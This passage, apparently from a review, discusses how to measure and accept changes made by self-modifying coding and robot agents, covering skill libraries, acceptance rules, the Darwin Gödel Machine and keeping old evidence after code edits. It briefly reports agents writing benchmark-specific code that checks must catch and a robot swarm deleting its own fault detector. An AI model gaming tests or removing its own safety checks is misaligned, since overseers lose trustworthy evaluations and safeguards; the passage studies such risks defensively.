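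SEAR's results also show the selection effect. GPT-5.6-sol submits drafts about twice as often as any other model, which gives it more chances of a lucky validation score. On RoboLab, its best-of-three winners scored 6.6 points lower on the held-out states than on the validation states. Opus 5's winners showed no drop, and the other models' winners dropped by two points or less.

### What the inherited library adds

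To show that a library helps, runs with it must score higher than both the original run and a rerun without it. Wang and colleagues examined 1,510 model-task combinations, excluding hardware faults. In 214 of them, all three repetitions without the library scored zero, and the library runs did better in 96 of those 214 (45%). Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, because a task that scored zero three times may have been unlucky and might succeed on a fourth repetition without any library. The result therefore does not establish that the library solved 45% of the tasks that were out of reach without it.

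To correct for it, Wang and colleagues compared both a library run and the third no-library repetition with the first two no-library repetitions. Where the first two had scored zero, the library run succeeded at least once in 32.5% of cases and the third repetition in 22.5%, so the library contributed 10 points. Where the first two had had some success, the library run beat their average in 33.7% of cases and the third repetition in 26.1%, a difference of about 8 points.

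This margin of 8 to 10 points is the difference in how often a run beats the reference, not a gain in the robot's success rate. It averages very different cases. On the original household tasks that had scored zero twice, a plain rerun did as well as a library run. Across all five families, the library added an average of 12.0 points of success where a model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without it. It added 0.9 points where the model succeeded more than 80% of the time, which left little to gain, and 3.0 points where the model succeeded less than 30% of the time and rarely reused what it had saved.

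A library can also lower an agent's success rate. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 46.9% of RoboLab trials without a library and in 42.4% with its own. Its library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects and had few checks on whether a grasp had worked. In the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent reused distances and thresholds from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed in the new scene.

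They then gave the same model libraries that other models had written. Its success rate rose to 60.6% with a library from Opus 5 and to 55.7% with one from Kimi-k3. Only the library differed, so the gain must come from its contents. GPT-5.6-sol could evidently use good saved code but had not saved much of it. But each of the other models contributed only one selected library, so it is unclear whether another library from Opus 5 would have helped as much.

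### Repetitions as the unit of evidence

Two library runs with DeepSeek-v4-flash had identical set-ups but ended 20.9 points apart, and two tasks scored 0% in one run and 100% in the other. More trials of the finished programs would not have revealed this variation. If an agent happens to save a good grasping routine early on, all later trials in that run benefit from it. Another run inherited a faulty success checker and finished far below the other two runs of the same set-up.

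The conclusion can depend on what is counted as an independent measurement. Opus 5's success on RoboLab rose from 61.9% without a library to 68.0% with one. Each figure comes from three repetitions, with 1,050 held-out trials in each. Treating all the trials as independent gives a 95% interval for the gain of about 4 to 8 points. Treating each repetition as a single measurement gives about −2 to 14 points, which includes zero, so the library may have no effect. The narrower interval applies to the particular programs these runs produced, but the wider one is appropriate for claims about the process, since those concern what another repetition would produce.

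Three repetitions are enough to detect a large effect. Kimi-k3's gain of 21.8 points from the library has an interval of about 12 to 32 points when calculated the same way, though both intervals are rough with so few repetitions. Smaller effects need more repetitions to confirm. If scores vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of 5 points, an experiment needs about 17 repetitions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. A single RoboLab repetition takes up to 210 hours of agent time.

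Wang and colleagues acknowledge that three repetitions are too few to rank the models firmly. A model that scores zero in three repetitions may still be able to solve the task. Each model also used its own coding tool, so the study compares combinations of model and tool. Their physical-robot results are based on one practice run per agent.

### Development records and frozen programs

A success rate can also mix results from different versions of the code. *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 91.1% for coding agents that practised eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, including stacking blocks, folding a towel and playing tic-tac-toe. As with the 104 tidying runs in *RoboRSI*, the code changed between attempts, so this figure does not measure the success rate of any single version.

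A success rate pooled across versions can hide a bad final version. Suppose an early program succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts and its successor in 98 of 100. The agent then edits the code to make it faster, and the final program succeeds in three of five attempts. The pooled rate is 111 out of 125, or 89%, but the results for the final program, which is the one that will run, are compatible with any true rate from 15% to 95%. Pooling can also make a good final program look worse, because it includes the failures of earlier versions.

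*PyRUA-REAL* reports both improvements and declines. The tic-tac-toe program's success rate rose from 50% in its first version to 100% in the next, fell in later versions, and then returned to 100%. For stacking, the success rate over a full cycle of building and dismantling the tower rose from 88.7% to 98.7% between two late stages. These results are useful signs of progress, but they come from practice, not a held-out test.

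The reported 91.1% average also combines results from programs that run without a language model with results from a system that uses one. Seven of the eight tasks ended with programs that run without a language model. The eighth, plugging in an Ethernet cable, failed in all four attempts with code alone and succeeded in 10 of 17 when a language model made decisions between movements. The average must include some of these assisted attempts, because seven perfect scores and a zero would average 87.5%.

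Wang, Bi and colleagues tested frozen programs on the simulated RoboDojo tasks and report an average success rate of 84.4% over five groups of tasks. But they give scores of 74.0%, 56.0% and 41.2% for three of the groups, so the average could be at most about 74%, even with perfect scores in the other two. Until they explain the difference, both the average and the group scores are weak evidence.

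In another of their experiments, agents revised programs for four simulated tasks five times, with different amounts of feedback. The final test ran the frozen programs on held-out layouts. Success averaged 15.3% when the agents had learned little more than whether each attempt succeeded, and 54.2% when they had also received video and the movements of the robot's joints. Each program had 18 trials, but each combination of task and feedback had only one development session. Better feedback is a plausible reason for the large difference, but the experiment could not measure how much results vary between sessions with the same feedback.

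In another comparison, agents received exact descriptions of the workspace and of where objects could appear, along with more time to explore and revise their programs. Held-out success rose by 11 to 37 points, depending on the task category. The paper acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the extra work.

### Writing useful changes and using them

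Even a well-controlled gain does not show which part of the system caused it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this question in software agents. The harness is everything around the language model that shapes its work, such as prompts, saved skills and notes. One model rewrote parts of the harness after seeing how earlier tasks went, and the same model or a different one used the updated harness to solve tasks. The researchers varied the two roles separately across seven models and three benchmarks, which covered software repair, online tool use and a mix of other tasks.

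Which model wrote the changes mattered little on average. Lin and colleagues tested each writer's changes on the same three models and measured the mean gain. The best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on each benchmark. On the mixed jobs, changes written by the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 points for those written by Claude Opus 4.6.

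Which model used the changes mattered much more. On software repairs, the weak Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points from a start of 3.6%, and the mid-level Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from 20.7%. Opus 4.6 gained only 2.6 points, perhaps because it already solved 74.2% of the tasks. The weak model often failed to apply what it was given. On the mixed jobs, it loaded a saved skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6, and when it did load one, it followed the skill's guidance only 14% of the time. A flat success curve can therefore mean that the changes were bad, or that the agent did not use good ones.

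Lin and colleagues' study is itself open to selection bias because it defines a user's benefit as its largest gain with any of three writers. On the mixed jobs, Qwen3-235B solved 4.7% of tasks with the original harness and 3.5%, 3.5% and 5.8% with the three rewritten ones. Its average result got slightly worse, but its reported benefit is 1.1 points. The published tables also give only one score per pairing, with no spread over repetitions. The 3.1-point gap between the best and worst writers on those jobs is about eight tasks out of 258, which a rerun might easily change. The 19.3-point gain on software repairs is much more reliable, since it comes from 500 tasks and the other two writers also produced gains of more than 17 points.

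These results seem to conflict with SEAR's, in which GPT-5.6-sol scored 18 points higher with Opus 5's library than with its own. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues average each writer's effect over three users, which hides larger differences for individual users. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the user, success on the mixed jobs ranged from 22.1% to 31.4% depending on the writer. The saved material also differs, since SEAR's libraries contain working robot code from hundreds of earlier tasks. It would be unwise to assume that any model can write the changes for a robot.

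### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known earlier attempt to test claim 3 in software. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine was a theoretical design that would change its code only after proving the change beneficial, whereas this system relies on tests. The newer system starts with one simple coding agent, built on a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each of 80 iterations, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system then runs the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

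Zhang and colleagues report that performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Lucky scoring cannot explain a rise this large. If all 80 agents had a true success rate of 20% and each attempted 100 tasks, the best would score about 30% on average. But the same benchmarks supplied the scores used to choose parents, so the final figures are not held-out results. The improvements reportedly also carried over to other language models and benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the agents had only adapted to the quirks of one test.

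The experiment included two ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so improvements never helped to produce later ones. In the other, there was no archive, and the system always built on the latest version. The full system outperformed both. The comparison with the first ablation matters more for claim 3. That version also made and tested a long series of new agents, so the full system's advantage over it suggests that better agents also made better modifications. The strength of this evidence depends on how many complete 80-iteration runs each condition had, because testing on more benchmark tasks cannot make up for too few runs.

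The system could not change the rules its self-improvement process used to choose parents and maintain the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Hyperagents* later made the modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive a whole family of descendants is. An agent with a modest score can then be worth keeping if its descendants do well.

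## Deciding whether to keep a change

An acceptance test decides whether to keep a change based on uncertain evidence, so it can make two kinds of error. It can accept a change that does nothing or does harm (a false acceptance), or reject one that would have helped (a missed improvement). For a given number of trials, a stricter rule makes false acceptances rarer and missed improvements more common.

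### A margin above the old score

Hu and colleagues kept a change to a RoboDojo program if it added at least four successes on the validation layouts. They describe this margin as one to two times the noise between reruns of an unchanged program, so the noise is about two to four successes. If the noise is normally distributed with that standard deviation, the chance of accepting a change depends on its true effect roughly as follows.

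| True effect of the change | Margin of 4 | Margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4–19% | 0–3% |
| 2 more successes | 23–35% | 0–8% |
| 4 more successes | 55–60% | 4–19% |
| 8 more successes | 87–99% | 55–60% |

A margin of four accepts most large improvements but also some useless changes. The share of accepted changes that are useless depends on how often the agent proposes useful ones. Suppose that 10 changes in 100 each add eight successes and the other 90 do nothing. The rule would accept nine or ten of the useful changes and between 4 and 17 of the useless ones, so a quarter to two thirds of the accepted changes would be useless. Useful changes were rare in the work of Hu and colleagues.

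The rule compares scores only on the task under repair, so it cannot detect damage to other tasks. Hu and colleagues guard against such damage by putting new behaviour in a shared function behind a parameter that is off by default, and by using unit tests to check that programs that don't use the parameter still behave identically on the test inputs. After development, the old tasks whose own code had not changed succeeded in 79.9% of runs, compared with 78.4% before. The comparison could have detected an average shift of about four points, so it rules out a large regression but not a small one.

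The published results also include a merge that the rule should have blocked. On a task in which the robot sweeps up blocks, validation success rose from 0% to 60% at one merge and fell to 50% at the next. Rerun noise might explain the drop, but a program that scores lower than its predecessor on the same layouts should not replace it.

### Recursia's three checks

Recursia changes code that many tasks share, so a bad change can do damage in many places. Chen and colleagues keep a change only if it passes all of three checks:

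keep = generality checks AND mechanism tests AND paired comparison

The generality checks are meant to detect code that works only on the benchmark. A change must not mention a task or a starting state by name, or contain a branch for one particular object or scene. Any fixed distance or angle needs a documented source, such as the robot's calibration. A program searches the new code for forbidden words and confirms that it compiles. This catches obvious cheating, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot prove the code is general, so a reviewer also checks where the constants come from.

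Mechanism tests then check whether the change does what its author intended. To test a change to perception, the system can replay recorded camera images and compare the old and new decisions. A change to the robot's movements needs new runs because a recording of the old movement does not show what would have happened under the new one. Tests of a new tool must show that it works as intended and stops safely when it gets a request it does not support.

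The paired comparison runs the old and new code from identical starting states. In Chen and colleagues' configuration, a change must gain at least two successes on the development states, which the coding agent has studied, and at least one on separate selection states from the same tasks. Within each of these two sets, it may lose at most one previously successful state per task. It may also lose at most one in each of two further sets of regression tests. A reviewer then inspects the new successes and failures. The agent that writes the changes never receives the details of the selection results.

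A change from the tenth iteration is an example of a clear pass. The robot had refused instructions that used words such as "front" and "middle" to identify an object. After the change, success on a task that involved placing something in front of a mug rose from 0 to 8 out of 10 on the development states, and from 0 to 7 out of 10 on the selection states.

In the ninth iteration, the agent changed how the robot lowered a book into a narrow opening. The change targeted a fault that had stopped the robot from releasing the book in eight development runs, and reduced that number to two. The rule still rejected the change because completed tasks rose only from zero to one in ten on the development states and stayed at zero on the selection states. Other faults in the approach and the grasp were now stopping the robot. The rejected change may have been a missed improvement, since the book task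 probably requires fixing this fault as well as the others.

In the eleventh iteration, a change raised the selection score from 7 to 11 out of 50, but it was rejected because the rule allowed at most one loss per task. On one task, putting objects in a basket, the robot's score stayed at five out of ten because it succeeded in two new states but failed in two where it had previously succeeded.

Whether the rejection was right depends on how repeatable the simulation is. If the same code always gives the same result from the same state, the two losses are real. But if each of the ten states succeeds at random half the time, even an unchanged program would lose two or more of them in about 76% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between reruns, so readers cannot tell how many good changes the limit rejects by accident. Rerunning every state on which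 the two versions disagree would settle this with little extra computation.

The rule for keeping a change can also differ between iterations. Chen and colleagues fix the thresholds before each iteration so that no one can adjust them after seeing a result. Because they allow different thresholds in the next iteration, the run as a whole has no single error rate.

### How well Recursia's accepted changes transferred

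Together, the accepted changes improved performance on the ten long test tasks. At the last point on a curve of success against the number of iterations, after 18 iterations, the success rate was 23.2% with moved objects and 43.4% with a changed task specification. But Chen and colleagues, who tested each task from 50 starting states, report 28.4% and 53.4% as their main result.

The paper only partly explains the gap. Each point on the curve comes from a single evaluation in which a language model used the frozen library to write one program per task in advance. Chen and colleagues do not state which version of the library, or which way of running it, produced the higher figures. If the language model made decisions during the run instead, that alone would probably not account for gaps of 5 and 10 points. When they compared the two methods on the library from the thirteenth iteration, deciding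 during the run gained nothing with moved objects and two points with changed tasks, although the sample was small, at 50 runs per condition.

Chance could also contribute. If all 500 runs per condition were independent, chance could plausibly produce the 5-point gap (p = 0.06) but would be unlikely to produce the 10-point gap (p = 0.002). However, all 50 runs of a task use the same generated program, so the runs are not fully independent. The results of a second evaluation with newly written programs might therefore differ by more than these p-values suggest.

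Recursia's lead over ASPIRE, the skill-library system that Chen and colleagues use as their main baseline, depends on which figures are compared. With the headline figures, the lead is 5.8 points with moved objects and 15.1 points with changed tasks. With the figures from the last point on the curve, it is 0.6 and 5.1 points. The two systems also used different grasp-planning software, which Chen and colleagues think may have put Recursia at a disadvantage.

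The rise from zero is too large for these doubts to undermine. It shows that the whole process worked, but not how much the acceptance rule contributed. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with individual cases but do not report a run with weaker checks, so the same repairs might have produced similar results under a simpler rule.

### Weighing repairs against losses

The developers chose the values for Hu's margin and Recursia's limits on losses. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which a change is certain to raise the average success rate in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. They study software agents whose language model stays fixed while the code and prompts around it change, but the argument applies to any system that succeeds at some tasks and fails at others.

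Let Z be the current version's failure rate. The change in the overall success rate then has two parts:

J(new) − J(old) = L + (1 − Z) × C

L is the gain from tasks that the current version fails, as a share of all tasks. C is the average change in success on the tasks that it completes. A task with mixed results counts partly in each group, so one that succeeds eight times in ten counts as 0.8 completed and 0.2 failed.

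Suppose that success on the working tasks changes by at most δ on average, counting changes in either direction. In the worst case all of that change is loss, so C is at least −δ. This gives

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

and the new version is certain to be better if

L > (1 − Z) × δ

Suppose a robot fails 30% of its tasks and the permitted change is 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Out of 1,000 tasks, the robot completes 700, and the change could break up to 35 of them. To guarantee a net gain, the change has to fix more than 35 of the 300 failures, or about 12%.

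A tester does not know any of these quantities exactly, so the acceptance rule of Cai and colleagues adds an allowance for error to each. The estimated L has to reach a threshold τ, the estimated change on working tasks has to stay below δ, and

τ − e_L − (1 − Z + e_Z) × (δ + e_D) > 0

where Z is now the estimated failure rate and e_L, e_Z and e_D are the possible errors in the three estimates. If each error is 0.01, the robot in the example needs an L of more than 0.053 instead of 0.035. If each error is 0.05, it needs more than 0.125, which means repairing over 40% of all failures.

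The bound that Cai and colleagues use requires about 740 independent tasks to estimate the failure rate alone to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 0.01. No physical robot could run that many trials for every proposed change. The bound is conservative, and paired trials would need fewer tasks, but a rule that guarantees improvement will still reject most small improvements because confirming them takes so many trials.

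This happened in an experiment by Cai and colleagues on data-science programming problems. A language model produced 288 outputs meant to improve a coding agent, and the acceptance rule, which had 48 validation tasks for each group of candidates, accepted two. When the researchers tested the candidates on other tasks, with three runs per task, about a third appeared to meet the same target, though that fraction is uncertain. The target was also loose. It allowed an average change of 0.50 on tasks the agent already solved, so meeting it would not guarantee a net gain unless the agent failed more than 90% of its tasks.

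One rejected candidate is stronger evidence of a missed improvement. Fresh runs showed, with 95% confidence, that it raised the success rate on the additional tasks by at least 5.6 points. In the original validation, its estimated L was 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but it was rejected because the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.038.

Simpler rules more often accept changes that don't help. Cai and colleagues describe a system called Self-Harness, which requires the total score to rise on at least one of two task sets without falling on the other. If a change has no effect and the scores are noisy, each score is about as likely to rise as to fall, so the change would pass about a quarter of the time, or up to a third when ties are common.

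### Errors over a series of changes

The more changes the agent submits, the more likely it is that a useless one will pass by luck, as also happens when a developer picks the best of many candidates. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one out of 20 is about 64%.

A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance can divide that 5% among the planned tests. With 20 tests, each one gets 0.25% and needs roughly twice as many trials as it would at 5% to keep the same chance of detecting a real improvement. Cai and colleagues use this method to prove that if the error probabilities of all the tests add up to at most 5%, then with at least 95% probability the final version beats the first by at least the sum of the minimum gains established for the accepted changes. The result holds even when later changes depend on earlier ones,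 but it assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same.

Other researchers have proposed statistical rules for the same problem. According to Cai and colleagues, the Statistical Gödel Machine (2025) limits the risk of adopting harmful changes across repeated tests. PACE (2026) tests one candidate at a time. Like the betting method for comparing two robot programs, it remains valid if the tester checks the results after every trial.

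A system can improve on average while losing a particular ability, such as a robot's ability to carry bowls. If the permitted change on working tasks is 0.05, a group that makes up 5% of them could fail completely, provided nothing else changed. Recursia's limit on losses per task guards against this within one round, but losses can still build up over many rounds. If every round compares the new version only with its predecessor, 20 accepted changes that each lose one point on the same task can add up to a 20-point loss, even though each change passed its test. Testing the latest version against a much older one, as Hu and colleagues did for their old tasks, can reveal such a decline.

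Reusing a validation set weakens the test for two reasons. First, the set records which tasks the old version failed, and after a repair the new version fails different ones. Second, a change can be adopted because it happens to suit the layouts in the set (a selection effect), and the next change then starts from a program that already suits them unusually well. Cai and colleagues therefore require new reference data after every adoption.

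Hiding the validation results from the coding agent reduces the problem but does not remove it, because every decision to keep or discard a change still depends on the same layouts. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their acceptance test results as evidence for accepting changes, not as an independent audit. In Hu's experiment, reusing the layouts seems to have done little damage, since held-out scores were only about two points below validation scores, even in scenes with new objects and rooms.

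### Small gains near the top

As a system improves, it takes more trials to confirm that another change helped. Suppose a change halves the failure rate. If success rises from 80% to 90%, a tester needs about 200 trials per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A rise from 98% to 99% takes about 2,300 trials per version, and one from 99.8% to 99.9% takes about 23,500.

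Cai and colleagues prove that for any test that limits false acceptances, whatever its choice of tasks or stopping rule, there are cases in which the number of runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap below perfect performance. Their own method needs more runs than this minimum, because several of its sample sizes grow with the inverse square of the gap.

A fixed allowance for losses can also stop progress. With δ = 0.05, a robot that succeeds in more than about 95% of its tasks cannot pass the rule, even if the tester knows every quantity exactly, because repairing all the remaining failures would not make up for the loss allowed for. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which subtracts the losses measured for the candidate instead of the largest loss allowed. A change that repairs a few failures and breaks nothing can then pass if enough trials show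 that it broke nothing.

### 123 rounds without a success

All these rules assume that the test measures what the developers want to improve. This assumption failed in the 123-round experiment that Wang describes. Coding agents rewrote the software of a simulated robot in a kitchen, and the target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. If other items were in the way, the robot first had to move them to another shelf. The task took about fifteen steps.

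The acceptance test was fairly demanding. It first recreated the exact recorded failure and checked whether the new code fixed it. Then it compared the old and new code on fresh scenes, including scenes from a task the agent never saw. The system later added tests for side effects on other skills. Changes kept passing the tests over several weeks of operation, but the agent never succeeded at the fridge task.

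Wang explains this with a simple model. If a task has m steps and p_j is the probability that step j succeeds once all earlier steps have succeeded, the probability of completing the task is

S = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m

The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. If a change improves only step j, the gain for the whole task is

gain in S = (chance of reaching step j) × (gain in p_j) × (chance of completing the rest)

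Suppose the robot finds the shelf in 40% of its runs and each of the next three steps works 50% of the time. It then reaches the fifth step, a grasp, in 5% of its runs. If a new grasping routine raises success at that step from 30% to 80%, and each of the ten remaining steps works 90% of the time, success on the whole task rises only from about 0.5% to 1.4%. Most rounds of Wang's experiment had four fridge runs, which is too few to detect that improvement.

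The grasp is hard to test for the same reason. Only about five of every 100 runs started from the beginning would reach it, so a tester would need about 400 runs to observe 20 grasps. Wang's system collected most of its evidence on the early steps and made almost all its accepted changes there. More than half of the fridge runs in the later part of the experiment failed at the first step, and almost none got past the fourth.

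A new grasping routine in round 118 came close to the imagined case. It beat the old routine in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, including a scene from the held-out task, but the robot completed no tasks in the next five rounds. In rounds 103 to 123, three of the four fridge scenes failed because the robot could not identify the top shelf, and the fourth failed at the grasp.

Recursia's simulated tasks show a similar pattern over just two steps. Chen and colleagues report ten runs in which the robot had to put a mug on a plate and then place a pudding. The mug ended up on the plate every time, but only one run completed both steps. In one of the failures, the robot could not find the pudding after placing the mug. Further improvements to placing the mug would not have helped.

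### Three conditions for a useful test

Wang argues that an accepted change can help only if the agent receives a correct description of the failure, the agent has the means to fix the fault, and the test can detect whether the fix helped. Each of these conditions failed at some point in the experiment.

The condiments started outside the robot's view, but the first error reports omitted this, so the agent kept changing how the robot chose between visible objects that looked similar. After the researchers corrected the report to include that no camera could see the target, the agent requested software for choosing new viewpoints and built a search routine around it. By round 16, the robot looked around when it could not find its target, and this kind of failure disappeared. Other reports were misleading for longer. When the arm stopped short of an object, the system recorded only that the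 gripper had not touched it, so the agent worked on the grasp instead of the movement.

The robot's vision software could find shelves but could not reliably tell which one was on top, and the agent could not fix this with the tools it had. It could not switch to a different kind of vision model by itself, so it wrote more and more geometric rules, and the routine for finding regions grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. Two recorded failures served as test cases. In each of 27 attempts, the agent fixed the same one and not the other. Wang separately tried a vision-language model, which identified the right shelf in all four recorded views. Four images are few, but the result suggests that the missing ability was available. The agents later installed models of this kind after a person suggested it, but the robot's code never called them.

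The acceptance test was also unreliable at detecting whether a change helped. At one stage, a change had to fix at least 60% of the recorded cases of a failure, but there were usually only one or two cases, so fixing one of two was not enough. At other times, the old code already succeeded on all the fresh scenes, so the required improvement was zero. About two dozen changes passed this way after fixing only failures that the agent had already studied. Random variation caused further errors. When the researchers reran the fresh scenes on which the old and new code had differed, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

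The measure of success has to match the decision, which is difficult for long tasks. Developers who count only completed tasks will reject real repairs to late steps, as may have happened with Recursia's book, but counting completed steps will lead them to accept repairs that the robot never gets to use. Wang suggests starting some tests just before the changed step by setting the simulator to a suitable state, which would give many more trials of the grasp for the same effort. The developers would still need full runs to find out how often the robot reaches that state by itself, and whether the states it reaches resemble the ones they constructed.

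Wang's explanation fits the records well, but it comes from one run in one simulated kitchen, without a comparison group. During the run, people made 113 repairs to the testing system, about twice the number of accepted changes from the agent. They also switched the agents to a different language model in round 76 and changed its reasoning setting in round 85. The run cannot show how much each problem contributed, or whether a better test would have led to a robot that completed the task. Wang presents his recommendations as hypotheses and proposes an experiment for most of them.

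A correct decision to keep a change may not stay correct. In round 36, a fix to how the robot found the top shelf passed every test and worked well when the robot used it. Later changes to the task programs altered the positions from which the robot looked into the fridge, and the old failure returned.

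## Whether earlier evidence still counts after the code has changed

When the top-shelf fix in Wang's kitchen experiment stopped working, its test results still accurately described the program from round 36, but the robot no longer ran that program. The same problem arises after every accepted change to a self-modifying system.

### The argument for starting again

The case for discarding old results runs as follows:

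1. Trials bound the failure rate of the program that ran in them.
2. Editing the code produces a different program.
3. The tester has no information about how the new program's failure rate relates to the old one's.
4. The old trials therefore put no bound on the new program's failure rate.

The argument is valid, and nobody disputes that trials measure the program that ran, but the assumption that the tester knows nothing about the edit is weak. If an edit only renames a variable, the program behaves as before and every old trial still counts. How much of the earlier evidence still counts therefore depends on what the tester can establish about the edit. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes behavior. The robot swarm lost its ability to repair itself because the new code left out one mechanism, and the bell-pressing robot did not act because a limit was two pixel rows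 too strict.

Restarting the trial count after each code change limits how low a failure rate the trials can show. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a failure bound one version's failure rate at about 0.1%. If the system replaces its code after every 100 such trials, the bound for the current version never falls below about 3%, however long the system runs. At five minutes per trial, one robot completes at most 288 trials a day, so a robot that rewrites its code every night cannot show a failure rate below about 1% from physical trials alone. Ten robots that share each nightly version could reach about 0.1% by pooling their trials, but not if each robot rewrites its own code.

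### Working out what a change can affect

Software engineers rarely validate a program from scratch after editing it. They trace which parts of the program depend on the edited part, which is called change impact analysis. They then run regression tests to check that the program can still do what it did before. To save time, they often rerun only the tests that execute the affected code.

The saving can be large. If r is the share of runs that use the edited code, the new failure rate is

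f(new) = (1 − r) × f(unaffected runs) + r × f(affected runs)

Suppose the old version completed 3,000 clean trials, and the logs show that 5% of them used the function that the agent has now edited. The other 2,850 trials still count, and they bound the failure rate of unaffected runs at about 0.1%. The tester then runs 100 new trials, all of which use the edited function. If none fails, the failure rate of affected runs is at most about 3%. The combined bound is about 0.25%, compared with 3% if the tester had thrown the old trials away. (Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

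The benefit shrinks as more runs depend on the edited code. If half the runs do, the same 100 trials give a combined bound of about 1.6%, and if all of them do, the old trials contribute nothing. This is a drawback of shared code such as Recursia's, where one edit can put the evidence for many tasks in doubt.

In robots, one piece of code can also affect another without any connection between them in the program. Wang's top-shelf routine, for example, failed because edits elsewhere had changed the robot's viewpoint. An analysis of which functions call which could easily miss such an effect. Testers can look for it by logging the conditions under which each unedited routine runs, such as the robot's position and speed. If the new version runs a routine in conditions outside the range of the old trials, those trials no longer cover it.

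For small pieces of logic, a computer can repeat the whole verification after every change. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, studied agents whose plans are finite-state machines, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. An evolutionary procedure alters the plans during operation, and after each change the system formally checks the new plan against critical constraints and repairs it if it violates one. Formal verification is slow, so most of the research went into making the repeated check faster.

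A similar approach could work for the freight-train controller, since a computer can rerun its roughly 600 test cases automatically. But those tests are complete only if the code has no additional internal states, and an edit may add some. Eder and colleagues point out that if source code analysis has established the number of states, the number of tests grows only polynomially with it. If the tester has to allow for unknown extra states, the number of tests grows exponentially with how many there might be. After an edit, the tester therefore has to repeat the code analysis as well as the tests.

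### Keeping safety functions out of reach

Developers can also divide the program so that the agent cannot edit the parts that prevent serious harm. A separate controller might cap the arm's speed near people, whatever speed the rest of the code commands. Because the controller never changes, evidence about it accumulates across all versions of the editable code. Zhu and colleagues suggested a separation of this kind after their swarm deleted its own fault detector.

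The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends the same approach, which it calls "code isolation". Developers put safety-critical software, such as flight control, on a separate development platform. They run comprehensive tests on changes to that software and limited tests on changes to noncritical software. According to the guidebook, most software changes will likely be noncritical, but isolation costs more at the start and needs a modular design. The guidebook lists isolation as a remedy for safety and security problems, but not among its methods for systems that learn during operation.

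Isolation works only for harms that a simple, independent limit can prevent. A speed cap can reduce the force of a collision, but it cannot stop a robot from putting a pan of boiling water on the edge of a table. The protected part must also have its own inputs. If the speed controller relies on editable vision code to detect people, an edit to that code can disable the controller.

A new version can also make the system more dangerous by relying on the protected part more often. Suppose the speed controller fails to act once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the old code needs it once in 1,000 runs, a dangerous movement gets through about once in a million runs. If the new code needs it once in 10 runs, a dangerous movement gets through about once in 10,000 runs, which is a hundred times as often, even though the controller is as reliable as before. Developers therefore have to measure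 how often each new version triggers its safety functions, which takes far fewer trials than waiting for those functions to fail.

### Pooling results across versions

Suppose 30 successive versions each complete 100 trials without a failure. Together they have 3,000 clean trials, which do support a bound of 0.1%, but only on the average failure rate of the 30 versions. If their failure rates are f₁ to f₃₀, the probability of a clean record is at most

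exp(−100 × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₃₀))

and this falls to 5% when the failure rates add up to about 0.03. The record fits 30 versions that each fail once in 1,000 trials about as well as it fits 29 perfect versions followed by one that fails three times in 100. Users have to live with the last version, so the average is of limited interest to them.

Pooled results support a stronger conclusion about the latest version if the tester can justify an assumption about how the versions are related. If no version is worse than the one before, the latest is at least as good as the average, so the 0.1% bound applies to it too. Acceptance tests are meant to reject changes that make the system worse, but they let some through. A weaker assumption is that no single change raises the failure rate by more than some amount d. With 30 versions, the latest version's failure rate can exceed the average by at most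 14.5 × d. If d is 0.01 percentage points, the bound for the latest version is about 0.25%. Confirming such a small d by testing would take tens of thousands of trials per version, so the tester would have to derive it from an analysis of the code.

Operators of driverless cars pool results across software releases because serious crashes are so rare. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers several years of software updates up to January 2025. The study found substantially fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks would predict, but it does not give a separate crash rate for each release.

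Calculating a separate rate of the worst outcomes for each release would show very little. Suppose a release covers five million miles before the next one replaces it. If there were no deaths, those miles would show only that the release causes fewer than about 60 deaths per 100 million miles, and that upper limit is 55 times the rate for human drivers. Minor collisions and hard braking are common enough to compare between releases, and a sharp rise in either would be a reason to stop combining the releases' records. The combined record is good evidence about the average performance of the releases it covers. Applying it to the next release requires assuming that the company will develop and check that release about as well as the earlier ones.

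### Evidence about the process that makes the changes

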